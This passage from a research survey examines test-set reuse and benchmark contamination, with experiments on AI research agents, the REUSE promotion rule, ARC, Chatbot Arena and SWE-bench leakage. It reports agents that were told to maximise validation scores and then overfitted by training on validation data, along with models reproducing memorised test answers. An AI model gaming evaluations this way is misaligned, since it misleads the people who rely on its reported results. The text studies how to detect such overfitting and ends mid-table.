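The theorem also requires that the referee know nothing about the test set. One item in the vocabulary, the training method AdaDelta, breaks the rule because it appeared in December 2012, after the contest. Arora and Zhang keep it because its original paper included no experiments on ImageNet. Neither message uses AdaDelta, so removing it would not change the results.

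The way ImageNet was built creates a less obvious difficulty. Recht and colleagues note that its organisers refreshed the validation and test sets in various years of the contest, rather than collecting all the pictures at once and splitting them at random. If some of the 2012 evaluation pictures were already in use in 2010 or 2011, methods developed in those years could contain information about them. Assuming that the referee doesn't know about AlexNet would not fully solve this, because older techniques could be affected too.

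### Trained weights and lucky seeds

The guarantee applies to the network the referee would train, not the one the researchers trained. The referee starts from different random values and ends up with different parameters, so Arora and Zhang count a result as reproducible only if the method works for most starting values, say at least half.

This condition excludes scores that depend on a lucky random seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half, so their advantage was almost entirely luck. A referee who trained this network would probably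 get about 94.4%, so the upper limit on the error should be calculated from that score, even if the researchers had published 95%.

Changing the seed can also change a network's true quality. Jordan found this after very short training, and when adapting a large version of BERT to a new task. In such cases the published network may really be better than the one a typical referee would get.

Researchers who want a guarantee for a particular network can include its seed in the message, using a command in Arora and Zhang's vocabulary. Naming one of 10,000 seeds takes 13.3 bits, which would raise ResNet-152's limit only to 7.44%. However, the seed has to produce the same network on the referee's computer. Arora and Zhang assume that hardware affects only the speed of training. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting parameters can alter a network's predictions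 as much as choosing a new seed, depending on the length of training. This casts doubt on the assumption, at least for exact copies. If the seed isn't enough, the message has to contain the parameters themselves, and the limit becomes meaningless.

### An upper limit, not a measurement

ResNet-152's population error may be far below the upper limit of 7.39%. The description length includes everything in the design that is new since 2012, whether or not test scores influenced it. If the inventors of batch normalisation had never seen an ImageNet score, the description would be just as long. A k-bit description shares at most k bits of mutual information with the test set, and may share none. A short description therefore limits how much overfitting there can be, but a long one is not evidence that any occurred.

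The limit could not be much lower for messages in general, because a majority vote among random classifiers gains roughly half of what the limit allows for its number of bits. The recipes for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264 are nothing like such a vote, but the theorem's limit does not depend on a message's content.

Measuring the adaptivity gap requires examples that nobody has tuned to. The developers of Inception-v4, another image network, could use ImageNet's test set, whose labels are kept secret on a server. They submitted a combination of models and got a top-5 error of 3.08%. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) presents this as verification that they had not overfitted to the validation images. Arora was thinking of other fields, such as genomics, astronomy and finance, where many researchers share one public data set. Some of the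 events they study happen only once, so nobody can collect a second test set, and an upper limit on the gap may be the best available evidence.

### Later uses

Arora and Zhang hoped that their calculation would become standard in the field. Later work has mostly replaced the hand-made counting rules. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to count the bits in English text. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by finding the short text, or prompt, that matches it best. People adjust these prompts until they work well on the training pictures, so the training error may be too low, just as the error on a reused test set may be.

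A prompt to which the language model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so natural phrases need fewer bits than strange ones. For ImageNet, this calculation gave an upper limit of 32% on the error rate, within six points of the actual test error. Comparable limits from earlier studies were 93% or higher. The method avoids guessing the number of bits per character, but it requires that neither CLIP nor the language model learned anything from the pictures in question, which is hard to establish for models trained on internet data. With few examples, even a short prompt can take too many bits to give a useful limit, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) looks for codes that represent good prompts in fewer bits.

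Bertran and colleagues stay closest to the original proposal, with an AI agent as the referee. Their theorem requires researchers to fix the permitted messages and how to decode them before seeing the validation data. They give every string of a given length the same penalty, which they admit is wasteful, and they leave open how to build a better code for research recipes. They state that the guarantee covers only the rebuilt model, though if it performs as well as the original, that is evidence that the original strategy was simple. An AI referee can also be biased, since it may have learned about the validation data before the experiment began.

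## Testing the short-description idea with AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that writes code, trains a model, reads the score and decides what to try next. Experimenters can reset agents between searches, so Bertran and colleagues could check whether successful strategies have short descriptions. If a fresh agent can match an earlier agent's result after reading a few words of advice, the strategy depends on very little information from the earlier scores.

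In these experiments, the agents tune their models to a validation set. A separate holdout set, which no agent sees, shows how well the models do on new data.

### An explorer, a compressor and a reproducer

The experiment uses three agents, all of them copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic:

1. The explorer repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and submits it for scoring. It sees the validation score but not the validation examples. Each model that beats all earlier ones becomes a checkpoint.
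2. The compressor reads the explorer's records and describes the strategy behind a checkpoint in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Other agents may check the description for gaps up to four times.
3. The reproducer receives only the description and the training data, and writes its own program. It sees no validation scores and may not search through seeds or settings.

The explorers ran for up to several hundred iterations on each of eight tasks.

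| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Checkpoints matched with 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables | predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression (artificial) | classify examples with 20,000 features | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | tell positive from negative sentences | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | classify pictures | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
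| CIFAR-100 | remove noise from pictures, as image generators do | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | classify pictures | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| HH-RLHF | predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The reproducers matched 38 of the 41 checkpoints, and the counts were the same with the longer, 64-token descriptions. The explorers' validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks, so there was little overfitting for the compression to remove.

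A reproducer matched an explorer if its validation result was at most 5% worse in relative terms, so 89.3% accuracy would match 94%. That tolerance is larger than most of the adaptivity gaps that earlier studies looked for. The result is good evidence that short descriptions capture most of a strategy's performance, but it can't show that the explorers' scores were accurate to within a point.

As a control, Bertran and colleagues gave some reproducers a blank description on six of the tasks. These reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first checkpoint, with 61.8% accuracy against its 57.3% on the gene data and 91.1% against its 90.5% on SST-2. The later improvements must therefore have come from the descriptions. The improvement was large on the gene data, where agents eventually reached about 75%.

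On two other tasks, the control shows a weakness in the 5% standard. Agents eventually reached about 94.3% on SST-2 and 81.9% on Folktables. The blank descriptions averaged 91.1% and 79.2%, close enough to count as matches for even the best models. Eight of the 38 successes come from these two tasks and provide little evidence about compression.

A separate, more informative test used WikiText-103. The explorer had developed a 12-layer language model with about 30 non-default choices, and the compressor described it in progressively fewer tokens, from 64 down to 4. Five reproducers worked from each description. Their holdout results were as good with 16 tokens as with 64, but much worse with 8. The 8-token description had no room for the batch size, the relative width of some layers or a normalisation step. Many of the other choices mattered little or were ones the reproducers would make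 anyway.

The formal guarantee for such descriptions is weak because it allows for every possible string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token description can hold about 530 bits. The guaranteed margin is then about 20 percentage points for the 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and 6 for the 50,000 Folktables examples. The agents' descriptions were lists of familiar settings, so they probably held much less information.

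### One bit per model

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer after each submission only whether the model had beaten its best one so far. This method resembles Blum and Hardt's Ladder but is stricter, because the Ladder also reports a rounded score.

On all eight tasks, the explorers that saw only this single bit did at least as well on the holdout data as those that saw exact scores. This fits the implicit-Ladder explanation, which holds that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements and so should lose little when exact scores are hidden. The test is only partial, because the bit still reports improvements too small to be convincing.

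The one-bit rule also gives a useful guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues fixed a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements in advance, and then counted the possible transcripts:

1. The explorer learns nothing about the validation set except the sequence of answers. If its training data and random choices are held fixed, each possible sequence leads to one particular model.
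2. The first submission always counts as an improvement. By the seventh improvement, the other six can have fallen on any of the remaining 49 submissions. That allows C(49, 6) = 13,983,816 sequences, or about 24 bits.
3. The models on this list do not depend on the validation examples, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply to all of them.

Dividing the permitted 5% probability of error equally among the seven checkpoints gives, for 5,000 examples,

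margin = √( ln(2 × 13,983,816 × 7 / 0.05) / (2 × 5,000) ) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points.

The first checkpoint has only one possible sequence and a margin of 2.4 points. For comparison, the margin for 50 models fixed in advance would be 2.8 points. If the explorer saw exact scores, each of the 49 earlier answers could take 5,001 values, and the margin by the same argument would be about 20 points.

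A sharper inequality for accuracies far from 50% narrows the intervals to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The validation and holdout accuracies differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The intervals are narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier checkpoints, which confirms that the agents made real progress.

### Agents told to overfit

Successful compression would mean little if overfitted models could be compressed too. To test this, Bertran and colleagues encouraged overfitting by giving explorers the labelled validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On five tasks they also shrank the validation set, to 200 pictures for CIFAR-10, and on two they added wrong labels.

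The explorers found that they could overfit by training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. Reproducers then tried to match each checkpoint from a 128-token description. They fell more than 5% short on all 38 overfitted checkpoints and on 6 of the other 64, so failed reproduction detected every case of overfitting with a false positive rate of 9%.

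The design nearly guarantees the perfect detection rate. The validation examples are new to the reproducer, so it should do about as well on them as the explorer does on the holdout set. If the explorer's validation result is inflated by more than 10%, the reproducer will nearly always fall more than 5% short of it. Some of the six false alarms may be cases of milder overfitting, since a gap of 8% counted as honest.

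The explorers in this test also overfitted by training on the examples themselves. For benchmarks, it is still unknown whether seeing only the scores can gradually produce an overfitting gap of a point or two. The experiment did not produce such a gap, and a 5% threshold would usually miss one.

### What the agents already knew

Both experiments assume that the agents have no information about the validation set beyond the bits the experimenters count. But all the real datasets are public, and Claude's training data may have included examples from them. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that such exposure explains their results. The explorers improved over many iterations instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the descriptions became very short. They acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive and suggest using datasets collected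 after the language model's training ended.

Those two observations make it unlikely that the agents had memorised the best recipes. They don't rule out a more general influence, because Claude has also learned which designs researchers have found to work on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, Bertran and colleagues made the validation and holdout sets by splitting the standard test set in half. Any advantage that familiar designs gained from years of published scores on that test set would therefore appear in both halves, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Fregonara and colleagues' tuning experiment has the same limitation.

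For the same reason, the 32-token descriptions do not replace Arora and Zhang's count of 426 bits for ResNet-152. Arora and Zhang's referee needs a full definition of batch normalisation, whereas the name is enough for Claude. One SST-2 description included an instruction to start from DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with millions of parameters, so that name stood for even more information. Bertran and colleagues prohibited pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet. Their experiments measure how much information one search adds to what an agent already has, which may be far less than researchers as a whole have learned from the test set.

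### Accepting only real improvements

Sun and colleagues designed a method called REUSE for AI systems that modify themselves. It also counts possible histories, but uses the count to decide which changes to accept. The researchers call an accepted change a promotion. A promotion is false if the new system is no better than the old one on the whole population.

Standard corrections for multiple testing account for picking the luckiest of several candidates and for testing over many rounds. Unlike them, REUSE also accounts for false promotions that arise because later candidates depend on earlier decisions about the same test examples.

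To test a candidate, REUSE looks only at the examples that exactly one of the two systems gets right. A candidate that is no better than the current system wins each of these with a probability of at most one half. REUSE therefore calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce at least as many wins, and promotes the candidate only if that probability is small enough. The limit depends on the candidate's share of the error budget:

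δ = α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ].

Here α is the maximum allowed probability of any false promotion in the whole run, t is the current round, p is the number of earlier promotions and K is the number of candidates per round. There are C(t − 1, p) · K^p possible histories with p promotions, and the remaining factor of K covers the current candidates. The first two factors divide α among rounds and numbers of promotions, so the shares add up to at most α. Half of each share is used for the promotion test and half for a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

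As the number of possible histories grows, each comparison receives a smaller share and needs stronger evidence. The smallest true improvement that the test can reliably detect is about

√( 2d · ln(2/δ) / n ),

where d is the fraction of examples on which exactly one of the systems is right. With d = 10%, α = 5% and eight candidates per round, this gives:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Smallest detectable improvement, 2,000 examples (points) | Same, 10,000 examples (points) |
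|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 3 | 660 million | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 6 | 21 quadrillion | 7.6 | 3.4 |

Sun and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable for a class of rules that promote a candidate when its measured advantage exceeds a threshold. Their proof resembles the majority vote among coin flips. An agent adds a small random change to each real improvement it proposes, and learns from a promotion that the random change happens to suit the test examples. After P promotions, the agent combines the successful random changes into a candidate with no true advantage. Measured in standard errors, this candidate's apparent advantage is about √P times that of a single change, so the rule will eventually promote it if the threshold rises too slowly.

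Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with other rules on Covertype, a dataset of forest plots, where the task was to recognise one type of tree cover. The language model Qwen2.5-7B proposed changes to a small prediction program for 200 rounds. Each rule had 30 runs, and 50,000 separate examples showed which promotions were false. The results with 2,000 test examples include:

| Promotion rule | Promotions | False promotions | True final improvement (points) | Overstatement by the test set (points) |
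|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, building on the current system | 390 | 75 (19.2%) | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Highest score, building on one of the four best systems so far | 429 | 89 (20.7%) | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Separate 5% significance test for each candidate | 193 | 4 (2.1%) | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 possible comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

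None of REUSE's 97 promotions were false, while the other rules had false-promotion rates of up to 20.7%. Because 97 is a small sample, REUSE's underlying rate could still be as high as about 3%. The false promotions did surprisingly little damage. The simplest rule made 75 of them and still ended with as much true improvement as REUSE, because its real improvements outweighed its mistakes.

The strict rule that divides 5% equally also avoided false promotions, but it achieved only a third of REUSE's improvement. REUSE's advantage comes largely from screening candidates on a separate development set of 20,000 examples. In further runs, it used the test set only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues had it test a candidate in every round instead, it made 1.0 promotions per run, fewer than the strict rule's 1.3.

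The final test still matters when screening is weak. With only 500 development examples and 10,000 test examples, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no real improvement. Without the test, ten runs produced six false promotions.

### Overfitting in ordinary use

The comparison rules in that experiment resemble those of existing self-improving systems, so false promotions are probably common in practice. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) found that almost none of their agents' measured progress carried over to test data. The agents used 100 trials to improve models for 22 drug-related prediction tasks. On average, the selected version was 4.1% better than the starting point on validation data, but only 0.3% better on test data.

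Ning and colleagues attribute this loss to choosing the best of many trials on small validation sets. The gap appeared in the first version the agents kept, as expected if selection exploits noise from the start. But the validation and test sets contained molecules with different core structures, so a distribution gap may also have contributed. Gains from model searches on two other collections carried over much better. In one, a 6.6% gain on validation data became 4.2% on test data, and in the other, 1.8% became 2.3%.

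Most evidence on agents comes from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the share of attempts winning medals would rise by 9 to 13 percentage points if agents chose their final submission by its hidden test score instead of its validation score. This difference overstates the harm from choosing by validation score, because choosing by test score also selects for luck on the test set, as in Fregonara and colleagues' tuning experiment.

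Hambardzumyan and colleagues then changed how they scored their own agents. They fixed the data splits, hid the labels, and used one part of the data to guide the search and another to choose the final submission. Their agents' average position on the human leaderboards rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. They conclude that the apparent overfitting in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, such as program errors and changing splits, rather than from agents memorising the data.

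How agents organise their search also matters. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured how far the submission with the best validation score fell short of the one with the best test score. This gap was 1.9 percentile points for one agent working in a single long session and 6.8 for the best of many independent attempts. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the long session had the smaller gap because the agent kept using the same validation procedure, which made its scores easier to compare. In a test on fewer tasks, the gap was 2.8 points for a single agent and 9.7 for three agents that exchanged messages. Part of each gap is unavoidable noise.

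None of these searches was nearly as long as the decades of shared use behind CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In one of the longest, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks. It kept a change whenever the validation score improved, and in the later phases every new idea built on the current best model. During one stretch of 29 experiments on CIFAR-10, it accepted six changes with an average gain of 0.17 points. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.23 points that Picard found between random seeds of another CIFAR-10 network, so some of the six gains were probably luck. Safdar and Saadeldin report no results on fresh pictures that could show how many.

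## Language-model benchmarks, where scores and questions both leak

Studies of image benchmarks could largely ignore the risk that models had already seen the test questions, because each benchmark came with a fixed set of training images. Developers of language models, however, often collect training text from the internet years after a benchmark was posted there. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test questions can get into training data: copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, fine-tuning data that resemble them, and developers adding them deliberately to raise scores.

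A drop in accuracy on fresh questions therefore has one more possible cause:

new test error − old test error = adaptivity gap + exposure effect + distribution gap + sampling error

Later models are more likely to have been trained on the old questions (exposure) and to use designs that scored well on them (adaptive reuse). Both effects tend to grow with a model's release date, so comparing older and newer models, as Recht and colleagues did for images, cannot separate them. A model older than the benchmark is subject to neither, so it can help check for a distribution gap but cannot help distinguish exposure from adaptive reuse.

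Keeping the questions secret prevents exposure but not adaptive reuse, as Allouah and Duchi point out.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 hidden tasks

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The private evaluation set has 100 puzzles. In the 2024 contest, entrants' programs attempted them on a machine without internet access, so the entrants learned only their scores.

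Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that ARC's hidden test set had not changed since 2019 and that four competitions had used it for their interim rankings. They estimate that participants had received on the order of 10,000 scores on it. They call this "a significant risk of overfitting" because each score can reveal a little about the hidden tasks.

A test of 100 tasks is too small to guarantee useful accuracy for nearly that many scores. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 13.6 percentage points for a single program fixed in advance, and 25.4 points for 10,000 such programs. With adaptive reuse, the worst-case rate of √(k/n) gives no limit. To keep the average gap below five points, the scores can reveal only 0.7 bits of information about the test set, but one exact score for a program that solves half the tasks reveals about 4.4 bits.

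These figures show that the guarantee no longer held, but not that the scores were wrong. If 10,000 equally good programs made independent errors, the best would gain about 19 points by luck. Real entries differed in quality, and many entrants shared their code, so the actual gain was probably much smaller. Taking a majority vote among random guesses also fails on these puzzles. A random grid is almost never correct, so random entries would all score zero and reveal nothing about the answers. Entrants could still use their scores to choose among working programs or to find out which kinds of puzzle the hidden set contains.

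The organisers also ran a second leaderboard for systems that use commercial models. They tested these systems on 100 "semi-private" tasks and 400 public ones, and regarded a system as overfitted if its two scores differed by more than ten points. One of the seven systems they list exceeded that threshold, scoring 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. For a system that solves half of all tasks, sampling error alone would produce a difference of more than ten points about 7% of the time. A 15-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, but exposure to the public tasks, tuning on them or a difference in difficulty could each explain it. Chollet and colleagues suspected that the two sets were not equally hard.

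For the 2025 contest, the ARC Prize organizers introduced ARC-AGI-2, with 120 semi-private tasks for interim scores and 120 private tasks for the final ranking. Entrants can no longer tune to the private tasks during a contest. If the same private tasks are reused for several years, the final scores from one contest can still influence entries to the next, but they provide far less feedback than thousands of interim scores.

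Hiding ARC's test puzzles does not keep its public ones out of training data. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched the numbers to the correct ARC colours, such as green for 3. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data contained many ARC puzzles and that practice on public puzzles now helps models with the hidden ones, though they could not measure by how much.

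A model that has practised on ARC puzzles solves more new puzzles of the same kind, so its score on the private set can accurately estimate its population error. The gain from practice is therefore not an adaptivity gap. The score is misleading only as a measure of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is what the organisers wanted to test.

### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena uses visitors' questions instead of a fixed test set that could wear out. Each visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

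Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models.

How much a company gains from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures from simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20. These cannot both be right under the same assumptions. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated variants differed by an arbitrary amount. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

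A simple calculation supports the lower figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points by luck. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly ten times the noise from voting. Nearly all of that gain would come from choosing a model that is actually better, which is not a bias.

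Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals, roughly ±20 points each, overlap. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from the noise. With intervals this wide, publishing the better of two scores raises the published score by about six points on average.

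LMArena also says that new votes after a model's release remove the bias. If a company tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena plans to label the model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias only to about seven points. Willison objected in *Simon Willison's Weblog* that LMArena's first reply ignored the main complaint, that companies could withhold their lower scores.

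A company can pick the best of 27 finished variants without adapting any of them to earlier results, so the study does not measure adaptive reuse. A company could also use the votes to design its next variants, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not trace this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether developers can learn from the Arena's questions. As the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning rose from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If it does, the mechanism resembles the one in ARC, because the model gets better at the kind of question on the test without having seen the particular questions.

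### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects, using tests to check each fix. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and selected 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tests are flawed. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score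 about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%, which is a form of saturation.

OpenAI's other reason is exposure. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem did not, and gave the approximate software version that had introduced it. If exposure explains all 31 successes, it added about six points to the model's score.

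To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 had the correct fix, and another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the extent of the exposure is unclear. The results also provide no evidence about the effects of adaptive reuse.

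In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been fine-tuned into assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write the next questions from the same test set, in order and with the answers. One reproduced a spelling mistake from the original.

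The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer without having been given any of them. They ignored differences in spacing and capitalization but did not accept paraphrases. Across 20 benchmarks, leakage varied greatly between models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, leakage was 96.3% for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, 73.8% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9.1% for a DeepSeek model and 6.7% for a Tencent model.

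Exact copies of test questions in a model's output are strong evidence that it was exposed to them. The main exception is WinoGrande, whose questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can guess one from the other. A low rate of exact copies is weaker evidence that a model was not exposed, since it may have learned from questions that it does not reproduce.

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The DeepSeek and Tencent models lost less than 1.5 points each.

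The Anti-Hack score is much too harsh as an estimate of what a model can do, because it also removes credit for leaked questions that the model could have answered anyway. Dividing ERNIE's remaining points by the share of questions that did not leak gives its accuracy on those questions:

| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
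| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 86% of the others. Exposure may have raised scores by more than this six-point gap, because the other questions could also have been in the training data. The study proves that exposure happened, but not how much it raised the scores. It also provides no evidence on adaptive reuse, since the method detects only copied text.

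### Fresh questions for language models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did for GSM8K what Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answers. Test-takers solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. People asked to find the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets. These results make a large distribution gap unlikely.

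The worst-affected models scored about eight points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Phi and Mistral did worse on them, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

To find out whether exposure was the cause, the researchers measured how probable each model considered the text of the old test questions. A model that has seen a text in training usually gives it a higher probability. Models that rated the questions as more probable tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and some models did not fit the pattern:

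- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but gave the test questions a fairly low probability.
- The Llemma models gave them a high probability, and their developers had found a few of the questions in the training data. Their scores hardly dropped.
- Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and the highest probabilities of all, yet similar drops.

Zhang, Da and colleagues conclude that exposure is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Choosing by score would be adaptive reuse, but it can account for only part of an eight-point drop. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The best of 100 equally good versions would gain at most about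 2.8 points by luck.

More recent comparisons modify the tasks or look for signs that models memorized them. MaxxBench, from October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. When Qin and colleagues reran it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They interpret this as overfitting to the original tasks. But the modified tasks may simply be harder, and similar drops in two models don't rule that out. A model older than the original tasks would be a useful control, as it was for GSM1k.

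The same study has more specific evidence about Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to complete at a computer's command line and checks their work with hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned apparent rules from these tests while solving nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. One task, for example, asked for four-part harmony without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the tests check. Feedback from scores alone could hardly have taught it such details, so exposure is the more likely explanation. However, an AI judge counted the mentions, and some of the apparent rules may have been good guesses.

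*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could fill in missing parts of benchmark questions. The models succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with those from existing benchmarks. This is evidence that the models had seen the existing questions, but it does not show how much that raised their scores.

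Experimenters who control the training data can measure the effect of exposure directly. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small models. With a single copy, error on the test fell below the level estimated for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on other text weakened the effect. The largest model had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different in leading models.

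A similar experiment for adaptive reuse would need three sets of questions from the same source. Organisers would publish the first, keep the second hidden but report scores on it, and keep the third hidden without reporting any scores until the end. The difference in scores between the second and third sets would measure adaptive reuse. The difference between the first and second would come mostly from exposure, though developers can also tune more freely to public questions.

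ARC-AGI-2 comes close to this design, with its public, semi-private and private tasks. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, cites the organisers' view that calibrated sets should give comparable scores if a system has not overfitted. But with 120 tasks in each set, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so comparing them would miss adaptivity gaps as small as those in the image studies.

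### A correction for the winner's curse

Many developers improve a language model's results without retraining it, by searching for a better prompt or a better program around the model. When luck inflates the winner's score, economists speak of the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. It estimates how well the candidates from a search would do on new questions when a fixed rule chooses among them:

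1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search did not use, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on one half, and turn the scores into weights.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten times in the experiments, and average the results.

A candidate with score s receives a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The weights change smoothly with the scores, which makes it possible to calculate a valid confidence interval. If the rule always took the highest scorer, a tiny change in the data could switch the winner. In a simulation with candidates of nearly equal quality, intervals based on the highest scorer contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with about 94% to 96% for intervals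 based on smooth weights.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 models and two search methods on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They calculated a reference value for the weighted rule and compared several reports with it:

| Questions and search method | Winner's score on the full pool | Winner's score on held-out halves | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
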